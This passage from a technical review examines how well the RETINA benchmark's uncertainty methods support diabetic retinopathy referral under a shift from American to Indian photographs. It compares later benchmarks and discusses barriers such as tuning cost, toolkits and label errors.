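Band and colleagues compared the models with a standard from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Specificity is the share of healthy eyes that a model correctly classifies as healthy. On the American photographs, only MC dropout and its ensemble met the standard. On the Indian ones, essentially every method did, including those whose AUC fell sharply once patients were referred. A hospital that checked only this standard, or only the AUC with no patients referred, could conclude that its program still worked in India, but it would not know whether the program refers the right patients.

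The standard has a narrower purpose than its use in RETINA suggests. Band and colleagues call it the minimum for deploying automated diagnosis, and Leibig and colleagues had earlier cited the same two numbers as the NHS programme's minimum thresholds. The numbers come from *The management of grading quality* (Taylor and Widdowson, 2015), which covers the staff who grade retinal photographs in England. These graders take online tests, ideally ten sets of 20 cases a year. A sensitivity of 85% or less, or a specificity of 80% or less, triggers a warning. At a sensitivity of 80% or less, a grader should stop unsupervised work until a review is complete.

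Taylor and Widdowson say that these limits came from the results of 1,200 graders in 140,000 tests and were meant to identify unusually poor performance. They also warn that passing does not establish how well a grader performs in daily work. The tests use cases on which three expert graders agreed, whereas RETINA keeps its wrong labels, so a model that fails to meet the limits on the American photographs might do better on the NHS's own cases.

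A pass also doesn't guarantee that a model would meet the required sensitivity and specificity in a clinic. A model passes if some threshold on its scores would achieve both, but a clinic that has only American data does not know which threshold that is for its Indian patients.

### Is referral in India no better than chance?

On Country Shift, referring the patients whose predictions were most uncertain lowered AUC for most methods but improved accuracy. All twelve entries were more accurate with half the Indian patients referred than with none, though the plain network gained only 1.4 points, within the variation between seeds. The deep ensemble's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. It made about 366 errors on the full test set and roughly 111 on the patients who remained after half were referred, compared with about 183 expected under random referral. Band and colleagues conclude that most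 methods fail on Country Shift because performance falls as more patients are referred, making their uncertainty no better than random referral. This conclusion is wrong for accuracy, and it understates the failure for AUC, which random referral would leave roughly unchanged.

The appendix gives averages over all referral rates, and the result depends just as strongly on the metric. On the Indian photographs, every entry beats random referral on accuracy, but none does on AUC. Even the mean-field ensemble has an average AUC of 92.0%, below its 93.2% before any referrals.

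Band and colleagues judged Severity Shift by accuracy and Country Shift mainly by AUC, which affects the contrast they draw between the two. In the Severity Shift experiment, nine of the twelve entries lost AUC when half the patients were referred, even on the familiar American photographs at grades 0 to 2. The mean-field ensemble fell from 85.2% to 77.7%. Band and colleagues call the uncertainty in that test reasonable because accuracy rose, but by the standard they applied to India in Country Shift, most of the methods would have failed even without a shift.

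AUC and accuracy can diverge in this way when few diseased eyes remain among the cases not referred. But the model also has a real failure in India, which appears when patients are grouped by the model's confidence. The error rates below are calculated from the published accuracies at 0%, 50% and 70% referral.

| Method | Errors among the least sure 50% (India) | Next 20% (India) | Surest 30% (India) | Surest 30% (United States) |
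|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 15.2% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 3.5% |
| MC dropout | 14.5% | 12.1% | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 17.4% | 4.2% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Mean-field ensemble | 19.7% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 3.3% |

For Indian patients, the plain network's most confident predictions were wrong almost as often as its least confident ones. The deep ensemble's uncertainty was useful for choosing the first half of patients to refer, but its most confident predictions were wrong more than twice as often as the slightly less confident ones. Referring more than half the patients therefore removed mostly correct predictions and left the confident errors. MC dropout's error rate on its most confident predictions was six times as high in India as in the United States.

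These errors are probably missed disease. It is hard for a model to reach 85% accuracy with an AUC near 50% unless it gives nearly all the remaining patients the same label, and that label is probably "healthy" because healthy eyes are the majority in India too. RETINA's published figures do not settle this, because they omit sensitivity among the Indian patients that each model kept. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026), a later referral test that uses the same Indian collection, judges safety by sensitivity, missed cases and referral behaviour, and the same figures for RETINA's models would have answered the question.

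So a clinic in India that used a deep ensemble and had enough specialists to see half its patients would have benefited from the model's uncertainty estimates, but it would have been wrong to assume that the other half were safe.

### Calibration and unfamiliar photographs

RETINA's appendix also reports how closely the predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes. On American photographs, MC dropout had an expected calibration error of 0.03, against 0.10 for the plain network. On Indian photographs, MC dropout's error rose to 0.09 while the mean-field ensemble's stayed at 0.06, so good calibration on the American photographs was again a poor guide to calibration on the Indian ones.

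Log loss rose from 0.29 to 1.07 for MC dropout and from 1.27 to 2.68 for the plain network. A program that gave every Indian eye the same 41% chance of disease would have a log loss of about 0.68, and ten of the twelve entries did worse. These ten ranked patients far better than such a program, which can't rank them because it gives them all the same probability, but a doctor could not have trusted their probabilities as stated.

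Band and colleagues tested whether models are less confident on photographs from a new hospital, as one would hope, by measuring how well uncertainty separates Indian photographs from American ones. A score of 50% means no separation, and a lower score means the model is more confident on the Indian photographs. Ten of the twelve entries scored below 50%, although all twelve were less accurate in India. The plain network and MC dropout both scored 37.6%. Only mean-field inference (51.2%) and its ensemble (52.4%) scored above 50%. Those two and the rank-1 ensemble, which scored 48.9%, were the only entries whose AUC in India rose when half the patients were referred.

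In Severity Shift, the relation is reversed. The radial ensemble was best at separating severe eyes from the rest, at 79.7%, but when half the eyes were referred, it still missed about 42% of the severe eyes it kept. MC dropout, the best method for referral, scored only 34.9% at this separation because it was more confident about severe eyes than about ordinary ones. A model can reasonably be confident about severe disease, which is mostly a stronger form of signs the networks had already learned, though Band and colleagues had expected a good model to be less confident about it.

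### What tuning on Indian photographs changed

The developers of the networks described so far had seen no shifted data. Band and colleagues repeated the work for a developer who has a few photographs from the place of use. They duplicated the 733 spare Indian photographs until there were as many as the 10,906 American tuning photographs. They then chose each method's settings by its average accuracy over all referral rates on the combined set. The networks still trained only on American data.

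The table shows average accuracy over all referral rates on the Indian test photographs.

| Ensemble | Tuned on American data | Tuned on both |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| Mean-field | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| Function-space | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| MC dropout | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Radial mean-field | 80.8% | 94.6% |

The radial ensemble moved from last place to first, and the rank-1 ensemble from first to fifth. Band and colleagues describe the new tuning as a significant improvement, which is true for eight of the twelve entries, but the other four became slightly worse. Readers therefore learn little from a ranking of methods under shift unless they know how the developers tuned each method, and Band and colleagues ask researchers to report this.

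The experiment can't show how much the Indian photographs contributed, because the team also switched the tuning score from AUC to accuracy. AUC doesn't depend on where the threshold between healthy and diseased is set. On American photographs, the radial ensemble selected by AUC had an AUC of 84.9% but an accuracy of only 74.2%, worse than calling every eye healthy. After the new tuning, its accuracy on American photographs rose to 87.2%. Much of its recovery in India may come from selecting settings by accuracy, which doesn't require Indian photographs.

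The same tuning on Severity Shift raised the share of severe eyes that the plain network found from 74.4% to 81.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on grades 0 to 2. For mean-field inference, the share rose from 71.5% to 79.8%, but accuracy on grades 0 to 2 fell from 87.8% to 83.7%. Half of the eyes in the tuning set were now severe, so the tuning favoured settings that were more likely to classify eyes as diseased.

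### The search for a cause

The models ranked Indian patients well before referral but badly among their most confident predictions. Band and colleagues first suspected that the larger share of diseased eyes in the Indian test set was responsible, but it turned out not to be the main cause. They tested this by drawing 10,000 photographs from the Indian set to match the American mix of disease grades, repeating many because the set has fewer than 3,000. On this rebalanced set, the AUC before referral was even higher. Referral worked slightly better than on the original Indian set, but at high referral rates it was still much worse than on American photographs, and the order of the methods hardly changed.

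Band and colleagues think cameras and patient demographics are the likely remaining causes, but they tested neither. The labels could also be a cause. Different experts graded the two collections, and if the Indian grades are more consistent, any model will appear to rank Indian eyes better. The Indian collection may also be easy in other ways. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* notes that dozens of papers report accuracies above 90% on it, but that those models do poorly on other collections.

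Results also depend on how the images are prepared. Band and colleagues varied the width over which they averaged colour, for the plain network, MC dropout and their ensembles. With 70% of patients referred, widening it by half raised the deep ensemble's AUC in India from 67.4% to 82.2% but lowered the MC dropout ensemble's from 62.3% to 58.3%. The same change slightly reduced both ensembles' AUC on American photographs before referral, so a developer tuning on American data would have had no reason to make it. This one setting can change AUC by as much as many of the gaps between methods in RETINA's main results.

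With a still wider average, the plain network and the deep ensemble both had an AUC of exactly 51.1% at that referral rate, with no variation between seeds, although their accuracies differed. Separate networks are unlikely to agree so closely by chance. Their most confident probabilities were probably so close to 0 or 1 that the computer could no longer rank them. Some of the collapse in AUC may therefore come from how the program handles ties between these extreme scores, but the confident errors counted above are real either way.

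Earlier experiments also suggest that referral can still work when a network is tested on a different collection of photographs from the one it was trained on. Leibig and colleagues trained MC dropout networks on the same American competition data and tested them on Messidor, a public collection of 1,200 photographs. For disease of grade 2 or above, AUC rose from 95.5% to 97.8% when they referred the most uncertain 30%. In a 2019 test by Filos and colleagues, referral also raised the AUC of every uncertainty method on Indian photographs, though their classifiers were much weaker. The referral failure in RETINA therefore depends on the network, its training and how the images were prepared, as well as on the country where the patients live.

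## Do its findings hold in later and larger tests?

RETINA's results suggest two general findings. No method gave the best uncertainty estimates in every test, and estimates that worked on familiar photographs could fail on photographs from another country. RETINA used one network and two collections of photographs, so both findings might be peculiar to them. Later benchmarks cover more kinds of image, more diseases and newer networks, and they support both findings. They also suggest a third that RETINA's results did not, which is that the uncertainty score that takes the least computation, based on the probability an ordinary network gives to its own answer, is hard to improve on.

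### Four research communities, one test

By 2022, four research communities were developing scores to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They worked on misclassified images, images unlike the training data, selective prediction and predictive uncertainty, and each had its own tests. Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to compare the four communities' methods directly. They trained networks on six datasets, including the tumour slides and wildlife photographs from WILDS, and tested them on both in-domain and shifted images. Some shifts changed the hospital or camera, some damaged the images artificially, and others introduced object classes absent from training. The main score was AURC, the average error rate among the cases a model keeps (lower is better).

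A common score was necessary because some methods change the network as well as its uncertainty estimates. Researchers studying misclassification usually measured only how well a score separates a network's errors from its correct answers. A method can do well on that measure by making the network less accurate, if the extra errors are easy to spot. ConfidNet, which trains an added module to estimate the probability of the true class, had beaten MC dropout on this measure, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result. But dropout also made the network more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, MC dropout had an AURC of 0.067 and ConfidNet 0.073, where lower is better.

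None of the specialised methods beat softmax scores across the whole range of tests. A softmax score is the probability that a network's last step assigns to its chosen answer. The table gives AURC for a convolutional network, the older type of image network that includes RETINA's ResNet-50.

| Method | Tumour slides, in-domain | Tumour slides, new hospital | Wildlife, in-domain | Wildlife, new cameras |
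|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.062 | 0.070 |
| MC dropout | 0.007 | 0.151 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| ConfidNet | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.004 | 0.218 | 0.101 | 0.089 |

Deep Gamblers, which trains a network to abstain, was the best of the four methods on slides from the training hospitals but the worst on slides from the new hospital. ConfidNet did well on both sets of slides but had about twice the AURC of plain softmax on the wildlife photographs. Because the tumour results varied so much between runs, Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs, and the small differences at the new hospital may mean little.

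The success of "simple" scores needs a qualification, because Jaeger and colleagues count the softmax score averaged over 50 dropout passes (MC dropout) as a simple baseline, although it takes 50 times as much computation as the plain softmax score. With the convolutional network, MC dropout had a better AURC than plain softmax on all six in-domain tests, which agrees with its good results on RETINA's American photographs.

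Jaeger and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. On it, MC dropout improved five of the six in-domain results but did much worse under shift. Its AURC was 0.304 at the new hospital, against 0.063 for plain softmax, and 0.145 with new cameras, against 0.071. As in RETINA, a method chosen for its in-domain results could have been the worse one for a new hospital.

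Methods for recognising unfamiliar images helped only when the images were very unfamiliar. One of them measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training set. It did slightly better than plain softmax (0.049 against 0.053) when a transformer trained on house numbers was given pictures of animals and vehicles, but much worse (0.158 against 0.070) when a transformer trained on CIFAR-100 was given new varieties of familiar classes.

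The benchmark also tested whether measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty each work best on the kind of data they are meant for. Mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, should do best on classes absent from the network's training data, and average entropy, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, should do best on in-domain images. Average entropy was generally better than mutual information in-domain, but mutual information had no similar advantage under distribution shift.

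These rankings use AURC, which is sensitive to a few confident errors, but the broad result does not depend on that metric alone. In *Failure detection in medical image classification* (2022), Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker compared nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets without a shift. They judged the scores mainly by how well they separated errors from correct answers, and no advanced method consistently beat the softmax baseline.

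Earlier studies may have underrated plain softmax because of a rounding error. When a network is very confident, the computer can round its probability to exactly 1, so many predictions tie for the highest score. On CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of the transformer's predictions at the usual numerical precision. The chance that a correct prediction had a higher score than a wrong one was 85.9% at that precision and 94.9% at double precision, although the network and its answers were the same. This makes it more likely that ties contributed to RETINA's identical AUCs near 50% at high referral rates.

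### Three eye diseases and 242,000 photographs

Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison on retinal photographs in *Beyond Accuracy*. They combined more than 242,000 photographs from 32 public datasets and trained models to detect diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma (damage to the optic nerve) or age-related macular degeneration (damage to the centre of the retina).

The researchers used three model configurations, all vision transformers. The first was pretrained on ordinary pictures, and the second, RETFound-Green, was pretrained on retinal photographs. The third was a version trained with focal loss, an objective meant to improve calibration. In every case the researchers froze the pretrained network and trained only a final layer that turns its features into a probability of disease.

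One of the uncertainty methods, test-time augmentation, gives the network 20 slightly altered copies of a photograph, for example with different crops or colours. It uses the average of the 20 predictions as the answer and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. The researchers also used standard deviation for MC dropout. For ensembles of five final layers, they compared standard deviation with measures based on entropy. The table gives AURC for the general-purpose network.

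| Uncertainty score | Macular degeneration | Retinopathy | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.126 | 0.167 | 0.078 |
| MC dropout, spread | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.078 |
| Test-time augmentation, spread | 0.052 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Ensemble, total entropy | 0.142 | 0.165 | 0.078 |
| Ensemble, spread | 0.154 | 0.190 | 0.106 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.172 | 0.216 | 0.132 |

Test-time augmentation more than halved AURC for macular degeneration but raised it for retinopathy. Both differences are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test photographs. The pattern was stronger with RETFound-Green, where AURC fell from 0.162 to 0.072 for macular degeneration and rose from 0.153 to 0.236 for retinopathy. With the focal-loss network, augmentation was worse than plain softmax for all three diseases. Even among retinal photographs, therefore, the best method depended on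 both the disease and the network.

The gain for macular degeneration is less useful than it looks. If the test photographs have the same share of disease as the datasets they came from, only about one in ten shows macular degeneration. A program that called every eye healthy and referred patients at random would then have an AURC of about 0.10, better than the 0.126 of plain softmax. The network was still wrong on 18.6% of cases after the least certain tenth were referred. If disease is that rare, missed cases cannot account for all of these errors, and many must have been false alarms. The false alarms are probably a side effect of training, in which the researchers gave the rarer class more weight.

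Augmentation may have helped mainly by reducing those false alarms. With RETFound-Green, it lowered AUC for macular degeneration from 88.3% to 81.0%, so the network became worse at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones even though its AURC improved. Jebeli and colleagues take this as evidence that AUC and AURC measure different things. They do not report how many diseased eyes the models missed among the cases they kept, which a clinic would need to know before using augmentation.

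Ensemble spread had a worse AURC than plain softmax in all nine combinations of disease and network. Jebeli and colleagues conclude that more computation does not guarantee better uncertainty. However, the result reflects the use of spread as the score more than the ensembles themselves. If five final layers all give a photograph a 0.5 probability of disease, their spread is zero and the photograph counts as certain, even though 0.5 is the most uncertain prediction possible. Total entropy would rank that photograph first for referral. The same ensembles were close to plain softmax in most settings when scored by total entropy, and the largest gap was 0.016. RETINA ranks patients by total entropy, so this criticism does not apply to its use of ensembles. MC dropout and augmentation might also have done better with an entropy score, but the comparison does not include that score for either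 method.

Specialised training did not reliably help either. RETFound-Green had a better AURC than the general network for retinopathy and glaucoma, but a worse one for macular degeneration. Focal loss made calibration worse for every disease. For retinopathy, the expected calibration error was 0.165 with focal loss, compared with 0.045 for the general network with ordinary training.

Conformal prediction was more consistent. With a target of 90%, the sets of possible answers contained the right one for 86% to 95% of photographs, whatever the disease, network or method. But the researchers calibrated the sets on a random fifth of the same pool of test photographs, which is close to the ideal condition for the guarantee. They also did not study how large the sets were. After referring the least certain tenth of photographs, the general network still misclassified about a quarter of the remaining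 retinopathy photographs, so its sets can reach 90% only by including both "diseased" and "healthy" for many patients.

### Why retinopathy looks worse than it did in RETINA

If a clinic accepts a 5% error rate among the photographs the model keeps, the general network with test-time augmentation could keep 60.8% of photographs in glaucoma screening and 57.3% for macular degeneration. For retinopathy, the best uncertainty method could keep only 5.3%, so a specialist would have to examine about 19 photographs in 20. The highest figure for retinopathy was 6.0%, from ranking photographs by the predicted probability of disease, which Jebeli and colleagues include only as a reference.

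RETINA's models did far better on American photographs. Even the plain network had an error rate of only 3.5% on the 30% of patients for whom its predictions were most confident. Several differences between the two studies could explain the better results.

The later models were weaker classifiers. Before any referral, their AUC for retinopathy was between 79% and 82%, compared with 87% for RETINA's plain network and 91% for MC dropout. Band and colleagues trained the entire network on retinal photographs, whereas Jebeli and colleagues trained one layer on top of fixed features. If those features do not capture a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, neither the final layer nor any uncertainty method applied to it can recover that information. Jebeli and colleagues acknowledge that training the full network might change the results. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yagci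 and Erten (2026) also treat it as an open question how much of a pretrained network's performance comes from its features and how much from the way developers adapt it.

Freezing the network also weakens the ensembles, because all five final layers use the same features and so miss the same information. For retinopathy, total entropy and its aleatoric part gave the same AURC to three decimal places with every network, which suggests that disagreement between the layers contributed almost nothing. The experiment therefore does not test deep ensembles as RETINA used them.

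The task was probably also harder. Jebeli and colleagues describe their target as referable disease, but they count 9,315 of the 35,125 EyePACS photographs (26.5%) as diseased. That matches the share at grade 1 or above, while only 19% are at grade 2 or above. Their count for the Indian APTOS photographs also matches grade 1 or above. So for at least these two collections, the models had to detect mild retinopathy too, which Leibig and colleagues had also found harder.

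Finally, the test photographs differ. The benchmark tests only on photographs that the original publishers set aside for testing, which leaves about 6,100 for retinopathy before the researchers remove a fifth for calibration. Two thirds of the 6,100 come from one collection, DDR, and none from EyePACS or APTOS. Different experts graded the pooled collections, and inconsistent grades would produce confident "errors" that no uncertainty method could remove.

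The experiment cannot show which of these differences matters most, because they all occur together. It gives good evidence that, for a final layer on a frozen network, plain softmax is about as useful for retinopathy referral as methods that need 20 or 50 times as many passes. The evidence is weak for fully trained networks. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test photographs but not for variation between training runs, which RETINA measured with six random seeds.

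The benchmark also does not test RETINA's second finding, that uncertainty estimates can fail under shift, because most of its test photographs come from collections that also supply training photographs. For some of what their benchmark omits, Jebeli and colleagues point to a separate study of retinopathy screening by Kim and colleagues, *Evaluating medical AI models beyond predictive performance* (2026). That study examines whether a model is uncertain about the same photographs as clinicians are, and whether its output remains stable when the camera changes or developers update the model.

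### A model moved to another collection

*Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* reports that image classifiers have lost substantial accuracy when researchers moved them from APTOS to IDRiD, even though both collections contain photographs from India.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Karim Mardhani examined how such a move affects referral. He used RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal photographs, and again trained only a final layer. As in RETINA, the task was to detect disease of grade 2 or above. His most sensitive model used a final layer designed to become less certain the more a photograph's features differ from those of the training set.

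On 366 APTOS photographs, this model missed 3 of the 154 diseased eyes. Mardhani referred the 73 photographs with the highest entropy, and these included all three misses. A randomly chosen fifth of the photographs would include all three less than 1% of the time, so the uncertainty was informative. But three errors are very few, and finding no misses among the 129 diseased eyes the model kept is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%. Mardhani also appears to have selected this version of the model for its sensitivity on the same 366 photographs, which would make the result look better than it would on new ones.

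He then ran the same model, without retraining, on 1,878 photographs from DDR. It missed 616 of the 844 diseased eyes. Referring the most uncertain fifth of cases to a specialist still left 519 misses. Referring a random fifth would have left about 493, so the uncertainty score was worse than chance at identifying missed disease. A variance-based score from the same layer left 478, only slightly better than chance.

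A model could learn to read DDR photographs. A Bayesian final layer trained on them had an AUC of 86.3%, against 58.3% for the model trained on APTOS. Referring a fifth of the cases by entropy reduced the DDR-trained model's misses from 129 to 72, where random referral would have left about 103 and referral by mutual information left 83. Entropy's advantage over mutual information agrees with the results of Jebeli and colleagues and supports ranking patients by total uncertainty, as RETINA does.

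The failure in RETINA lay mainly in the most confident predictions, whereas on DDR Mardhani's model could hardly tell diseased eyes from healthy ones, so even a good uncertainty score could have helped little. Mardhani tested only the special final layer on DDR, not the plain one, so the failure could be due to the special layer, the frozen features or the small training set of 2,930 photographs. He draws no conclusion about this type of layer in general.

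His study includes a control that RETINA lacks, which is lowering the probability at which the model calls an eye diseased. A clinic can reduce missed disease this way without any special measure of uncertainty. On APTOS, lowering the threshold to 0.20 removed all the misses but raised false alarms from 30 to 67. The plain final layer could also reach zero misses this way. On DDR, a plain layer trained there had no misses at a threshold of 0.03, but it gave false alarms for 928 of the 1,034 eyes without referable disease.

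Mardhani argues that referral is the better approach because a person reads the doubtful photographs, whereas a lower threshold labels them diseased. On APTOS, referral would have saved specialists little time. They would have seen 216 photographs (73 uncertain and 143 that the model called diseased), compared with 221 under the lower threshold. The two approaches differ more if a trained grader can quickly clear the doubtful photographs, or if false alarms cause patients harm or expense. RETINA's referral curves treat cases that the model calls diseased as handled by the model alone, although in a screening programme those patients would also see a specialist.

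*RetinaGuard* (2026) describes a system that screens for several retinal diseases and aims to keep unsafe results below 5%. Its AUC fell from 97.4% on its original collection to 66.3% on a second one, partly because the second collection's labels, which come from keywords, are unreliable. Mutual information from MC dropout did not rise with the errors, averaging 0.029 on the first collection and 0.027 on the second. The system's learned risk score did rise, from 0.36 to 0.49, which reflected the change between collections. But the score was poor at identifying which photographs the system had misread, and its AUC for that task fell from 76.6% to 55.8%. The system referred 87.4% of the new photographs, and its rate of unsafe results was still 6.8%.

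## Which barriers to reliability research do such benchmarks lower?

Five barriers make it hard for a researcher to test whether a new uncertainty method would also fail on photographs from another collection. The researcher needs clean data, medical knowledge to frame the task, working versions of the rival methods, and enough computing power to tune them all fairly. The fifth barrier is the custom of comparing methods on the UCI tables, which may make a paper that omits them harder to publish. RETINA and its software lower the first four barriers for anyone studying retinopathy, but there is little evidence that many outside researchers have used them.

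### Medical knowledge and clean data

Filos and colleagues thought researchers kept testing new methods on toy data partly because realistic tasks required expert knowledge. They therefore built the medical details into the benchmark's scoring, so a user could supply a model and get back its performance at each referral rate. Band and colleagues did the same for RETINA, with advice on task design from Jorge Cuadros, the head of EyePACS, and Jan Brauner, a medical doctor at Oxford. Users don't have to work out which grade calls for a specialist or how to prepare photographs from different cameras.

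That user also inherits any mistakes in the benchmark. RETINA treats the NHS's limits for human graders as a standard for deploying automated diagnosis, and someone who relies on the benchmark for medical knowledge has no reason to question this. The code also presets the width for the colour averaging, which strongly affected the results in India.

RETINA's code for the Indian collection starts from the raw photographs and a table of their details, and prepares them in the same way as the American ones. Band and colleagues suggest that clinics with their own photographs copy this code. Jebeli and colleagues did similar work for 32 datasets, releasing lists of which photographs belong to training, validation, testing and calibration, along with the code that finds and crops the retina. They also looked for photographs that appeared in both the training and test data. They used a pretrained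 network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then inspected by hand any pair whose lists had a similarity above 0.98. Later users can skip this tedious check. But some of the collections don't identify patients, so different photographs of the same person may still appear in both the training and test data.

Medical researchers often know the disease but not the uncertainty methods. Gheiji and colleagues wrote a tutorial for these researchers, with 19 sessions and programs that run on free graphics processors. They tested it by giving extracts to 20 language models, whose average score on 100 multiple-choice questions rose from 68.0% to 74.2%. So the tutorial contains relevant knowledge, but the test can't show whether a radiologist who works through it could run a sound experiment.

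### Rival methods in ready-made form

RETINA's code belongs to a larger collection that Nado, Band and colleagues (*Uncertainty Baselines*, 2021) built because researchers often compared new methods with badly tuned old ones. The developers complain in their introduction to the code (Google, *Uncertainty Baselines*, 2020) that everyone had to write their own versions of the standard methods. Even on standard tasks, projects differed slightly in their networks, settings or data preparation, which made their results hard to compare.

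A baseline in this collection is one method, tuned and trained on one dataset. The collection launched in 2021 with 83 baselines, covering 19 methods and nine tasks. Each combines a network, a training dataset and at least five scores, which can include accuracy, calibration, performance after referral and computing time.

The baselines share code for loading datasets and building networks, but each has its own file for training and evaluation. A researcher with a new idea can copy the file for MC dropout on retinal photographs and change only the part that concerns dropout. Nado and Tran (2021) explain in *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* that they deliberately added no new programming concepts. They set each method's options through ordinary Python flags so that nobody would have to learn another library. Because the files don't depend on each other, contributors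 could use different frameworks. For example, RETINA's function-space method uses JAX, while most of the others use TensorFlow.

The drawback is that a programmer who finds a mistake in code copied into ten files has to correct it ten times, and combining two methods means writing a third file. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a library, based on the PyTorch framework, with one shared routine for each kind of task, such as classification or regression. Methods plug into these routines, so a correction to a routine reaches every method that uses it, and a user can build an ensemble of MC dropout networks from existing parts. Automatic tests cover about 98% of the code.

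Torch-Uncertainty can also save, for each score, the version of the network that did best on it during training. By comparing these versions, a developer would have noticed that the settings that gave RETINA's radial ensemble its best AUC also gave it poor accuracy.

Lafage and colleagues criticise Uncertainty Baselines for offering fewer methods and not integrating them. Uncertainty Baselines keeps its methods separate by design, which suits someone who wants to change one method more than someone who wants to combine several. For eye screening, their newer library leaves more work to the user. It comes with 27 datasets, but the ones they name are mostly everyday photographs, street scenes and tables, and none is a retinal collection.

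Other toolkits have the same gap. For *A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (2022), Pintz, Sicking and colleagues ran six GitHub searches and examined the 30 most popular results from each. Only 11 of these 180 projects met their criteria, which included offering several methods, working with a broad range of data or networks, and having adequate documentation. Many of the others were code for a single paper or had no clear focus on deep learning. Uncertainty Baselines isn't among the 11. Pintz and colleagues don't explain why, but a collection of separate experiments may not have counted as a toolkit.

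They argue that the effort of implementing uncertainty estimates often keeps people from using them. A variational network, for instance, needs specially written layers and its own training objective. Most of the 11 toolkits supply such parts, but only two have comprehensive tools for evaluating the estimates. A toolkit can save a researcher from rewriting MC dropout, but the researcher still has to find a realistic task to test it on.

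### The cost of tuning

RETINA used over 100 days on Google's specialised chips (TPUs) and 20 days on graphics processors (GPUs), mostly for methods that other people had invented. Testing six methods on two tasks, with at least 32 settings for each pair, takes at least 384 training runs, close to the 400 configurations that Band and colleagues report. Researchers can use the same runs to tune with or without shifted photographs, because that choice only changes which run they pick.

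The table shows roughly what a newcomer with one new method would have to add to match that standard if they tune without shifted photographs. The chip time assumes that the new method trains about as fast as the average of the six.

| | RETINA's six methods, paid once | One new method, paid by each newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning runs (32 settings, two tasks) | 384 | 64 |
| Final runs (six seeds, two tasks) | 72 | 12 |
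| Extra runs for ensembles | 0 | 0 |
| Chip time | Over 100 TPU days and 20 GPU days | About 17 TPU days and 3 GPU days |

The released results reduce the number of runs the newcomer needs from 532 to 76. Those 76 runs still take 17 TPU days, which is a lot for a student and more than anyone needs to test a method on the UCI tables.

Retinopathy researchers received more help than others, because when Nado and Tran announced the collection in October 2021, they had released all the tuning results and trained networks only for the retinopathy task. Nado and colleagues also report that they tuned the early retinopathy baselines by running 50 trials over a wide range of settings, then 50 more over a narrower range around the best ones. A newcomer can start from the narrower range, at least for a method that resembles an existing one.

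The saving depends on using the same kind of network and similar chips. All of RETINA's results are for ResNet-50, whereas the retinal benchmark of 2026 uses only vision transformers. The ranking of methods can change with the network, as Jaeger and colleagues found for MC dropout. A researcher who wants to test a new method on a transformer therefore has to retrain the methods it is compared with, and loses most of the saving in the first column.

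Google warns that reproducing the baselines often requires TPUs. They can run on other hardware, but the number of processing cores often determines the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each training step. If each core handles 16 photographs, eight cores process 128 at a time and one core processes 16. RETINA may be especially sensitive to batch size because it weights diseased eyes by their share of the current batch. About 3% of random batches of 16 would contain no diseased eye, while a batch of 128 almost always contains at least one.

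Jebeli and colleagues froze the pretrained networks in their benchmark, so extending it takes much less computation. Other researchers need to train only the final layer, and they can also download the final layers that Jebeli and colleagues trained. Freezing the networks also makes the classifiers weaker, as described earlier, so a method that looks useless in this benchmark might still help a fully trained network.

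They also put a public demonstration online, where anyone can upload a retinal photograph and see the predicted probability of each disease and several measures of uncertainty. In their example, the model predicts macular degeneration with high confidence although the centre of the retina is partly hidden, but users can see from disagreement within an ensemble that the prediction is uncertain. The free hosting service doesn't have enough memory for the ensembles, so visitors have to run those on their own computers.

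### Publishing without the toy comparison

Filos and colleagues blamed the reliance on toy tests partly on the lack of a standard alternative. RETINA is now one, but researchers have to be willing to build such benchmarks, and the work has often earned little credit. Oala, Maskey and colleagues (2024), in *DMLR*, give the example of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In October 2023, the original publications by the people who collected the handwriting had fewer than 150 citations combined, while the neural network paper that researchers usually cite for the dataset had 60,000.

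NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, and Band and colleagues published RETINA in it that year. The track helps people who build benchmarks more than it helps inventors of new methods, who still have to satisfy reviewers used to seeing results on older benchmarks.

Those tables remain in use. Uncertainty Baselines includes UCI data, and Torch-Uncertainty has a loader for nine UCI regression tables. RETINA gives researchers another test to cite, but it has not replaced the old one. Of the five barriers, this one has the weakest evidence of improvement.

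### Downloads, licences and wrong labels

RETINA's data take up more than 80 gigabytes. Downloading that much takes just under two hours at 100 megabits per second, so storage and processing are probably a greater burden than the download. Each user also needs an account with Kaggle, the competition website that hosts the American photographs, and must accept the dataset's licence, according to the GitHub instructions for the 2019 benchmark. Users of TensorFlow's loader for these photographs must also download them from Kaggle by hand.

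Everyone who uses a shared dataset also gets its wrong labels. These errors can still bias a comparison even though they are the same for every method, because a method that has learned the graders' habitual mistakes scores higher for repeating them. RETINA's users could correct this only by having experts grade the photographs again, which requires the medical help that the benchmark was meant to make unnecessary.

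### Upkeep and use

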